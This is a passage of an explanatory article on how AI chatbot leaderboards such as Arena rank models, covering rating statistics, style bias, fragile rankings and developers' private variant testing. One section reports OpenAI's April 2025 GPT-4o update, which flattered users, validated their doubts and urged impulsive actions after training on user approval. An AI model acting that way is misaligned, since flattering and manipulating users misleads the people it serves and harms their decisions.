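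Ameli and colleagues tried simple tie rules on Arena's data and found errors of more than 10% on ties. A single constant could not describe how often every pair of AI models tied. When they let the tendency to tie vary from one AI model to another, the error on ties fell about a hundredfold, and predictions of wins and losses improved by a similar amount. This is good evidence that simple tie rules fit Arena's votes poorly, but weaker evidence that the ranking is wrong, since a statistical model can predict ties badly and still put the competitors in the right order.

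### When one strength is not enough

Preferences can be circular. If C instead beat A in 60 of their 100 votes in the worked example, while A still beat B in 60 and B still beat C in 60, each model would win 100 of its 200 votes. The fit would then give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair, which is off by 10 percentage points. No other set of scores would fit better. A reader would see a three-way tie and miss that users have a clear preference within every pair.

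This can happen even if every user is consistent. For example, programmers might rank the models A, B, C, while students rank them B, C, A, and novelists rank them C, A, B. If the groups are the same size, two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No ranking of the three models can agree with all three majorities.

Disagreement among users causes problems even when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose programmers choose A over B 75% of the time and writers choose B over A just as often. With equal numbers of each, the two models tie, which describes neither group. If programmers grow to 70% of voters, A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 points, though neither model has changed. A real example is Magistral Medium, which ranked differently among younger and older people in HUMAINE. Separate leaderboards by topic or type of user help,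 but each has fewer votes and so wider margins of error.

Ameli and colleagues instead let the strengths of related models vary together, so the same gap in average strength can mean different win rates for different pairs. They used the results to sort models into tiers, which may be a more accurate summary than a strict order when scores are close.

When one strength per model is a poor fit, the scores and ranking also depend on how often each pair of models met. In the circle example, suppose that A and C have met only 10 times, with C winning 6. The fit now mostly follows the other two pairs and puts A about 105 points above C, even though C won 60% of their battles. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, uneven pairing would make some scores less precise but would not bias them.

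Arena's reweighting is meant to limit this. The standard method weights each vote by the inverse of how often its pair met, so the 10 votes between A and C would each count ten times and the three models would be level again. This makes the scores noisier, because a third of the total weight rests on 10 votes. Reweighting also can't make up for missing opponents. If C left the arena and Arena dropped its votes, A would be 70 points above B, and the remaining votes would show no sign of a circle.

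Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison of rating systems. The researchers fitted each system to part of the data from Arena and from their own collection, then checked the rankings against win rates in the held-out part. Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks each rating's uncertainty, gave the most consistent results, especially when some models had many more comparisons than others.

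This is not a strong reason to abandon Bradley-Terry, since Arena-Rank came out later and includes reweighting. But the researchers' test is useful for anyone who builds or audits a leaderboard. It involves holding back some votes, predicting the win rate for each pair of models, and looking for pairs where the prediction is consistently wrong.

### What two votes can change

A ranking can be fragile even when the Bradley-Terry model fits well. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model came first. Their main data set had 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena. There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two of them, so trying every combination was impractical.

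They started with the pair of models whose scores were closest and estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between them. They then removed the votes that contributed most to the higher-scoring model's lead and refitted all the scores, which confirmed that every rank change they report occurs when those votes are removed. The search can miss sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking, so a ranking that passes the test may not be robust.

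Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Removing three changed the top five, and removing just one changed the top ten. In the two votes that decided first place, one of the GPT-4 previews had lost to a far weaker model, once to Vicuna-13B and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One prompt was a question about how to package Python code, and the other was a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The researchers had GPT-5.1 judge which answer a typical user would have preferred, and it chose GPT-4's both times.

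Upsets change scores the most because the fit adjusts to the difference between the result and the prediction. A loss by a 95% favourite has nearly the largest effect one vote can have, while an expected loss has little. Even so, removing one such upset raises the score of a model with 2,500 votes by only about a third of a point. The gap that two votes closed was therefore probably less than a point, small enough to call a tie.

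The other data sets show how much depends on the size of the lead.

| Data set | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
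| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench did best because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of it, but MT-Bench also had only six models, and its contest for first place was between GPT-4 and the first version of Claude. In the Chatbot Arena data, removing every battle involving the second-place model raised the number of votes needed from 2 to 38, and removing the second- to fifth-place models raised it to 63. The basketball result is also evidence against blaming careless voters, because nobody voted on who won those games.

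The researchers also tried removing votes at random. The Chatbot Arena leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials when they dropped 1% of the votes (about 575), and in 97% of trials when they dropped 0.1%. In the other data sets, the leader stayed first after every random 1% cut. The dramatic results depend on removing exactly the right votes, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Ranks based on confidence intervals are less fragile, but they don't remove the problem. Using them, Huang and colleagues had to drop 29 votes instead of 2 to change which models shared first place in Chatbot Arena, and 160 instead of 18 in WebDev Arena. Some fragility remains because two models count as tied if their intervals overlap even slightly and as different if they just miss, so a tiny change can move a model across that boundary.

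The study shows that first place can depend on very few votes, even when the whole data set is large, because most votes on a leaderboard provide little evidence about which of the top two models is better. By the same arithmetic, removing about 50 well-chosen wins would have erased Gemini 4 Carbon's 4-point lead in mid-November. That is roughly 0.0005% of the 9.2 million votes on the board, but more than 1% of Carbon's own 4,273 votes. The 10-point margin of error already meant that a 4-point lead could be chance. The study does not show that Arena's votes are bad, that anyone cheated, or that a model in 300th place might really be the best.

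## Separating what an answer says from how it looks

A Bradley-Terry fit counts every vote as evidence of a model's strength, whatever the voter was reacting to. Someone who asks two models about airline baggage rules can see at once which answer is longer, which has headings and which sounds more confident. If one answer gives the wrong weight limit, they will notice only if they know the right one or look it up.

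### What a quick vote can miss

Mistakes like that are common. Arena had AI search agents check more than 1.3 million factual claims from about 130,000 text battles, and the agents rated about 87% of the claims true. Answers contained five such claims on average. If errors occurred at random, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false one.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations between people and chatbots. It found only 12 answers that made factual claims, 9 of which had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Voters can catch errors if they know the subject, but people often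 ask about things they don't know.

### How strongly votes follow appearance

LMSYS, which built the arena, first measured the effect of appearance in *Does style matter?* (2024). Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation (a typical difference), the longer answer should win about 56% of the votes. That advantage is worth 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between the first and fifteenth models in November 2026. Lists, headings and bold text each added less than one percentage point. But when LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

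Other arenas show a different split between length and formatting. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a much smaller arena where the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, yet lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 27% per standard deviation when tested alone, by 19% alongside other formatting, and by 11% with length and language also included. Varied vocabulary, which Arena's style control doesn't measure, had the strongest positive effect in that last fit.

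Answers from models with web search also have citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on such answers and found that people preferred longer ones and ones with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the study used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with voters' preferences almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association. Voters seem to have rewarded the presence of sources without opening many of them. The study is correlational, though, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

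The table converts these effects into win rates between two equally strong models when one answer has one standard deviation more of a feature. The researchers scaled the features differently, so the figures are comparable only within each arena.

| Arena | Feature | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Length | 56.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Lists | 50.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Bold text | 50.5% |
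| Search Arena, 2025 | Length | 58.3% |
| Search Arena, 2025 | Number of citations | 55.2% |
| Compar:IA | Varied vocabulary | 53.9% |
| Compar:IA | Bold text | 52.6% |
| Compar:IA | Length | 52.0% |

Tone affects votes less than it first appears to. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But when the analysis controlled for length, formatting and model strength, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and emojis had almost no effect. The cheerful answers probably won partly because they were longer or came from better models. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of battles, which LMArena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me".

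Voters also reward correctness. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring the traits that votes encourage, reports a strength of 0.17 for structured formatting in Chatbot Arena's data, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confident statements. Admitting uncertainty scored −0.05, so answers that did so tended to get fewer votes.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They had a language model score the accuracy of 256,634 Arena answers from 0 to 10, then estimated how much voters valued accuracy with style and model identity held fixed. Voters valued accuracy more than any other attribute, which is good evidence against the view that they care only about how an answer looks. But about 15% of the answers scored 3 or lower, and many of those may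 have failed in ways that anyone could see. We therefore can't tell from this result how often voters catch a wrong date in an otherwise good answer.

### Style control, step by step

Style control works like Arena's corrections for the left-hand and same-maker biases. It adds features such as answer length and formatting to the rating model, to estimate strength with their effect held fixed. In the version that LMSYS introduced in 2024, the features are length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature in each battle, the software computes a relative difference:

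style difference = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a difference of 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The software then rescales each feature so that their coefficients are comparable, and adds all four to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + (length coefficient × length difference) + the same term for headings, lists and bold text

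The fit estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. The leaderboard shows only the strengths, which predict the result of a battle between two answers of equal length and formatting.

Suppose A and B meet in 1,000 battles. In 800 of them, A's answer is three times as long as B's, so the length difference is 0.5. In the other 200, B's answer is three times as long as A's, so the difference is −0.5. Length is the only style feature in this example, to keep the arithmetic short.

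| Battles | A's wins | A's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 440 of 800 (55%) | +35 |
| B's answer is longer | 80 of 200 (40%) | −70 |
| All battles, plain fit | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | +14 |
| Equal length, style-controlled fit | 47% predicted | −18 |

The plain fit puts A first by 14 points. The style-controlled fit assumes that extra length helps both models equally, so it places the difference in strength halfway between +35 and −70, which puts B first by 18 points. In this fit, writing three times as much adds about 53 points.

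If A's answer had been three times as long in all 1,000 battles, these votes could not have shown whether A won because its answers were longer or because their content was better. A real leaderboard avoids this problem by estimating one length effect from battles among all its models. The equal-length result is also a prediction, and no battle in this example had answers of equal length.

When LMSYS introduced the correction, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Adding tone and emojis to the correction in 2025 lowered Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customised for human preference, according to an LMArena statement that Willison (2025) quotes. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues' full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

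### Which leaderboards use it

Arena's text leaderboard applies style control by default, according to the *Chatbot Arena* entry on LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores. So anyone who quotes a text score without changing the settings is probably quoting an adjusted one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also uses style control.

On 26 August 2025, Arena instead made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and said it would study those effects. The effect of length also varied within search. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, its coefficient was 0.334 across all prompts but 0.156 when people wanted to look up a fact. Citations are also hard to classify as style, since a link to the right page may be what the user asked for.

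### What the correction can get wrong

Longer answers often contain more useful information. If someone asks how to renew a passport, the longer answer may be the one that lists the documents to bring. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and gave the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If good models write longer answers because those answers are more useful, style control removes some of the credit they should get.

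*RSI Arena* found that a model's typical answer length had a correlation of 0.78 with its plain rating and 0.72 with its style-controlled rating. Either the models that wrote more really were better, or the style control removed only part of the advantage of length. The votes alone are not enough to tell which.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjustment made the rankings better measures of capability. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems right, because a buyer who sees a large gap between a model's two ranks can tell that its position depends on how it presents its answers.

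The result also depends on which features the operator measures. Adjusting for formatting alone left Compar:IA's ratings very close to the originals, with a correlation of 0.967. Also adjusting for length and language lowered the correlation to 0.931. There is no obvious point at which to stop adding features, and some candidates, such as varied vocabulary, could be signs of good writing.

Another limitation is that style control applies the same coefficient to everyone. Fradkin and colleagues found that people differ widely in how much they like tables and long answers. In their simulations, choosing among ten models' answers based on the prompt alone won 54% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample. Choosing based on both the prompt and the user's preferences won 65%. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro what the user liked worked about as well. A style-controlled score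 may therefore suit a buyer who plans to give a model instructions about length and format, while the plain score is closer to what people get with the default settings.

Randomised experiments would give better evidence than any of these regressions, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some. Miroyan and colleagues randomised one feature, showing citations either in the model maker's own format or in a standard one, and found that the format made no significant difference to the votes. A similar test could show voters the same answer with and without bold text.

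### The dispute over votes for wrong answers

Even a perfect correction for style would not reveal which answer is true. Fradkin and colleagues found that differences between models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in judged accuracy. The rest was among answers from the same model. A model probably writes its right and wrong answers in much the same style, so a reader can't rely on appearance to tell them apart.

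Surge AI, a company that sells competing evaluation services, argues that this makes Arena's rankings worthless. It reviewed 500 of Arena's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as large. Another misstated when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge blames users who skim for two seconds and reward length, bold text and emojis.

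The cake pan is a convincing example of a bad vote, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't explain how it chose its 500 votes or treated ties. If it counted only votes for one answer or the other, coin tosses would have produced about the same rate. Yet when Miroyan and colleagues had experts check 100 votes, the experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The arena's own 2024 check found more agreement, though between unevenly matched models. Surge also gives no data for its two-second figure, and LMArena's analysis found that emojis had almost no effect.

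In 2025, LMArena defended its voters in general terms, without mentioning Surge. It argued that unpaid people who vote on their own prompts do so out of genuine interest, and that they include experts whom labelling companies can't hire. That may explain why voters take care, but they can still miss errors.

Arena comes closest to separating content from appearance with the factuality ranking it launched on 14 July 2026. Arena acknowledged in the announcement that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy, and that an attractive answer may hide clear errors. A system extracts the claims it can check on the web from each answer, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle", and a wider margin counts for more. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true overall and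 loses when they are false. By default, the combined score gives factuality results a weight of 25% and human votes 75%.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between human preference and factuality. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as factuality counted for more in the score. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level. This supports the milder part of Surge's complaint, because a high rank from votes is a poor guide to which of two good models makes fewer false claims.

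The new ranking has weaknesses too. It relies on AI agents to decide what is true, and it can't judge the 24% of text battles in which neither answer makes a checkable claim. Averaging also makes one serious mistake look small in a long answer. A medical answer with nineteen true claims and one wrong dose would score about 95%. The ranking is optional, and Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says it is under "Corrections" in the filters.

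### The flattering version of GPT-4o

People also tend to like answers that agree with them, which matters more when developers train a model on their approval. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train other models. The reward models favoured answers that agreed with the user about as much as people did, so a model trained to get high scores from them could learn to flatter.

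OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

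OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it can favour agreeable answers. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes added to the problem. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

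OpenAI did not attribute the problem to Arena votes, but its own tests before the release had a similar weakness. It had given the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between answers and usage with those of other users. The users with the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. It said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch, even when users' ratings were good.

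## How developers can tune and select models for a leaderboard

Before releasing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested how much its own users liked it. Arena lets developers run a similar test on Arena's users, who vote on an unreleased model under an anonymous label. A developer can use the results to find its best model. But it can also test many versions and publish the one that scored highest by chance, train on the conversations from the tests, or enter a version that customers will never receive.

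### Publishing the best of many tries

Suppose a developer tests ten private variants that are all equally good. Each variant gets about 1,200 votes, which gives its score a standard error of 10 points. Some will score too high by chance and others too low, and the developer publishes the one with the highest score.

These errors roughly follow a normal distribution, so any one variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 15 points above its true strength. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. Half the time, then, the best of the ten is at least 15 points too high. The average error is almost the same:

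expected inflation = standard error × expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution

The highest score among ten variants is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest among 27 is expected to be 2.00 above it, so the best of ten should score about 15 points too high and the best of 27 about 20.

| Equal variants tested | Expected inflation, 1,200 votes each | Expected inflation, 3,000 votes each |
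|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

The first few extra variants matter most. Scores near the top of Arena's text leaderboard are so close that a 20-point gain could move a model past many others.

Luck in a variant's early votes doesn't carry over to new ones. If a variant scores 20 points too high on its first 1,200 votes and then collects 3,600 more, its combined score should be only about 5 points too high. Counting only the new votes would remove the inflation.

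In practice, variants also differ in real strength. Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The winner's score should then be about 45 points above the average variant's strength. About 36 of those points reflect real strength and 9 are luck, because the standard deviation of true strength is twice the standard error.

Those 36 points are a real improvement at winning Arena votes, but if the variants differ mainly in length or warmth, the one voters like best may not be the most accurate.

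### How many variants developers tested

Private variants don't appear in Arena's published data, so outsiders had little idea how many there were until 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources that covered about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and the others were at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere enters its own models on Arena, so it competes with the companies the paper criticised. The authors disclosed this and explained that they began the study because one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few battles.

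To find the private variants, the researchers wrote a program that ran 5,864 battles on the site from January to March 2025, about 150 a day, and asked the models who they were. Arena discards such battles, so they should not have affected the rankings. Many of the private models gave answers that named their maker, such as "Llama, trained by Meta."

The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main arena, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the vision arena, where people ask about images, which brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

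These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. LMArena's own experimental entries named OpenAI or Google as their maker, and the researchers had to reassign them by their labels. The period also favoured a high count for Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. But LMArena did not dispute that count in its reply, and it had celebrated more than 300 pre-release evaluations in an anniversary post that spring. Willison noted that users enjoyed trying models early, but he was surprised by the scale of the testing.

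Singh and colleagues described this as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity to test. It argued that larger laboratories submitted more variants because they built more of them.

Both sides have a point. LMSYS's 2024 policy described anonymous tests, private results and a developer's right to withdraw a model. But it described testing one unreleased model and did not mention testing dozens at once. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that the old wording was unclear.

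LMArena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is decent evidence that smaller companies could get access if they asked, but weaker evidence that they knew to ask, because Cohere had never tested a private variant before the researchers began their experiments.

### How much the testing helped

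In one of those experiments, the researchers submitted Aya Vision 8B twice under different labels without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly objected that the identical copies' scores were not meaningfully different, because their margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 20 points each, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. But that gap was enough to move a model four places, and a developer free to choose between the results would have published the higher one. The 38-point gap between the two larger models was slightly more than chance would usually produce, so one of them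 was probably better at winning votes.

The researchers also simulated a developer whose variants had an average strength of 1200. Testing 20 variants raised its best score by about 50 points. (Their summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which conflicts with the main text and appendix.) In another simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several and publishing the best, while the rival could submit only one.

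LMArena argued in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the 100-point figure depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. It ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues also calculated an effect of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Their approximation runs somewhat high, and the more exact calculation in the table above gives 14. Their 50-point figure is larger mainly because it includes real differences between variants. LMArena was right to separate the two effects, since helping a developer find its best model is a reasonable use of a benchmark.

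Still, LMArena understated how much luck could inflate a score in practice. Its calculation assumed at least 3,000 votes, but by its own account it had been listing pre-tested models after 2,000. The minimum is now 1,000, and with that few votes the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. The real gains from testing many variants may also be unfair to any developers who don't know they can do it.

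### Who receives the conversations

Testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives the user's prompt from every battle the model is in. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers may have to rely on public data or, under the old policy, ask for a sample of up to 20% of their models' battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated how much data each developer could have received from its share of all appearances in battles.

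| Developer or type of model | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together | 62.8% |
| All closed models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The researchers classified models by licence. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence may restrict how they use it. Meta's Llama models are in the open-weight group, so the rows overlap.

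LMArena objected that the researchers reported open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "open". Adding the open-weight and open-source rows gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The concentration among four companies remains under either definition.

Some developers received a larger share of the prompts than others, partly because they tested more variants. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some models more often than others. On one day in February 2025, GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers sampled, while the highest daily rate for any model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. These peaks come from small samples, and GPT-4.5 was new at the time. LMArena replied that it favours the best models regardless of who makes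 them, and that the biggest laboratories often have several.

The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by the spring of 2025, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 89% of open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of closed models. Developers get no new data from a model that no longer appears in battles.

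Retirement can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models while the mix of tasks gradually changed, and removing one model halfway through changed the final order. This is good evidence that retirement can cause errors, but it doesn't show how large they were on Arena, because the simulation used extreme reversals, with one model beating another 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on the other. In a second simulation, with seven models, the fitted ranking put several in the wrong order when too few pairs had met.

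### Training on Arena conversations

Singh and colleagues tested whether the data was useful by training three copies of a small Cohere model. The copies differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The remaining examples covered instruction following, other languages, mathematics and code.

They then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

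| Arena's share of training examples | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's best-known number, a gain of "up to 112%", is the relative increase in a win rate on ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, as judged by GPT-4o. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so the experiment did not demonstrate a 112% gain on Arena itself.

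That objection is right, but the experiment is still informative. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's, which makes some gain on Arena likely, though the correlation may be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena conversations. The copy without Arena data may also have seen less ordinary chat in training, so other chat data might have helped it too. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the training mostly taught the model to handle Arena-style prompts rather than adding to its knowledge.

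Some Arena prompts also recur. Of the single-turn prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including close matches. A developer could gain a little by training a model to memorise answers to these, but most of the benefit probably comes from learning what Arena's users tend to ask and which answers they like.

The study does not show that any company trained models on its Arena data, though the researchers considered it likely. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, LMArena defended the practice, arguing that helping models fit the preferences of millions of people is a good thing. This defence is fair when a model's users want what Arena's voters want, but it is less convincing for a company that needs correct figures in a report, because voters often miss factual errors.

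### The Maverick that Meta did not release

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 as a model that anyone could download. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta promoted an LMArena score of 1417 but attributed it to an "experimental chat version". That version, which ranked second, was different from the downloadable model, and testers soon reported that Maverick performed much worse elsewhere.

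LMArena then tested the released version. It entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of the models ranked above it, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had been out for some time.

Luck probably explains little of this 30-place difference. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score only about 20 points too high by chance, while first and 27th place were 44 points apart even on the more crowded board of November 2026. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and the tuning seems to have worked. The Decoder suggested that voters may have liked detailed, well-structured answers with clear formatting. But style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so it removed little of the advantage.

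Meta told journalists that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But nothing on the leaderboard showed readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said it would update its policies to prevent such confusion.

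The case combined private testing with special tuning. In its NeurIPS abstract, *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer named Meta, but described a developer that tested 27 private variants before taking second place with one public model. The number of variants attracted more attention, but the tuning probably did more to mislead buyers. A lucky score falls as new votes arrive, but the experimental version could have kept its high rank for as long as people voted on it, without becoming any more relevant to someone who downloaded Maverick.

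### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five demands of LMArena. The table compares them with the rules that Arena last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Demand in 2025 | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private scores only with the developer, who may withdraw a variant |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several variants, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
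| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Arena decides which models to retire, without quotas |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena clearly adopted only the last of these. To address lucky scores, it instead marks a pre-tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes after release. In 2025 LMArena planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The new rule applies to every pre-tested model but does not specify a number of votes.

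How well this works depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from before the release, which the policy doesn't specify. If Arena combined 1,000 of those votes with 1,000 from after the release, the score of the best of 27 equally good variants would still be about 11 points too high. Dropping the old votes would fix the score, but readers still would not know how many variants the developer had tried, so they could not tell how much effort had gone into pleasing Arena's voters.

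The rules are much stricter about special versions like Meta's. A model must be publicly available to appear on the leaderboard. A developer that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept its second place without releasing the experimental version.

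Developers' access to data may have grown. The 2024 policy limited them to samples of up to 20% of the votes from a private test. Under the current policy, Arena shares conversation data from such tests to help developers improve their models, with no stated upper limit. Only 20% of battles must be between public models alone, so developers could collect conversations on unreleased models from most battles. Arena also tells developers when their tests begin and which labels their models have, which Singh and colleagues warned could make false voting easier.

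### Who pays for the leaderboard

Developers have strong reasons to use all these advantages. Reiter (2025), who counted Chatbot Arena among the leaderboards he most respected, argued that a high position had become worth real money, especially from investors. He also suspected that complex evaluations like Arena are easier to game than multiple-choice tests, even though they predict usefulness better.

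Arena's incentives have changed too. In 2024 its makers said it was funded only by unconditional gifts of money and computing credits. In September 2025 the company launched AI Evaluations, which sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on feedback from Arena's users.

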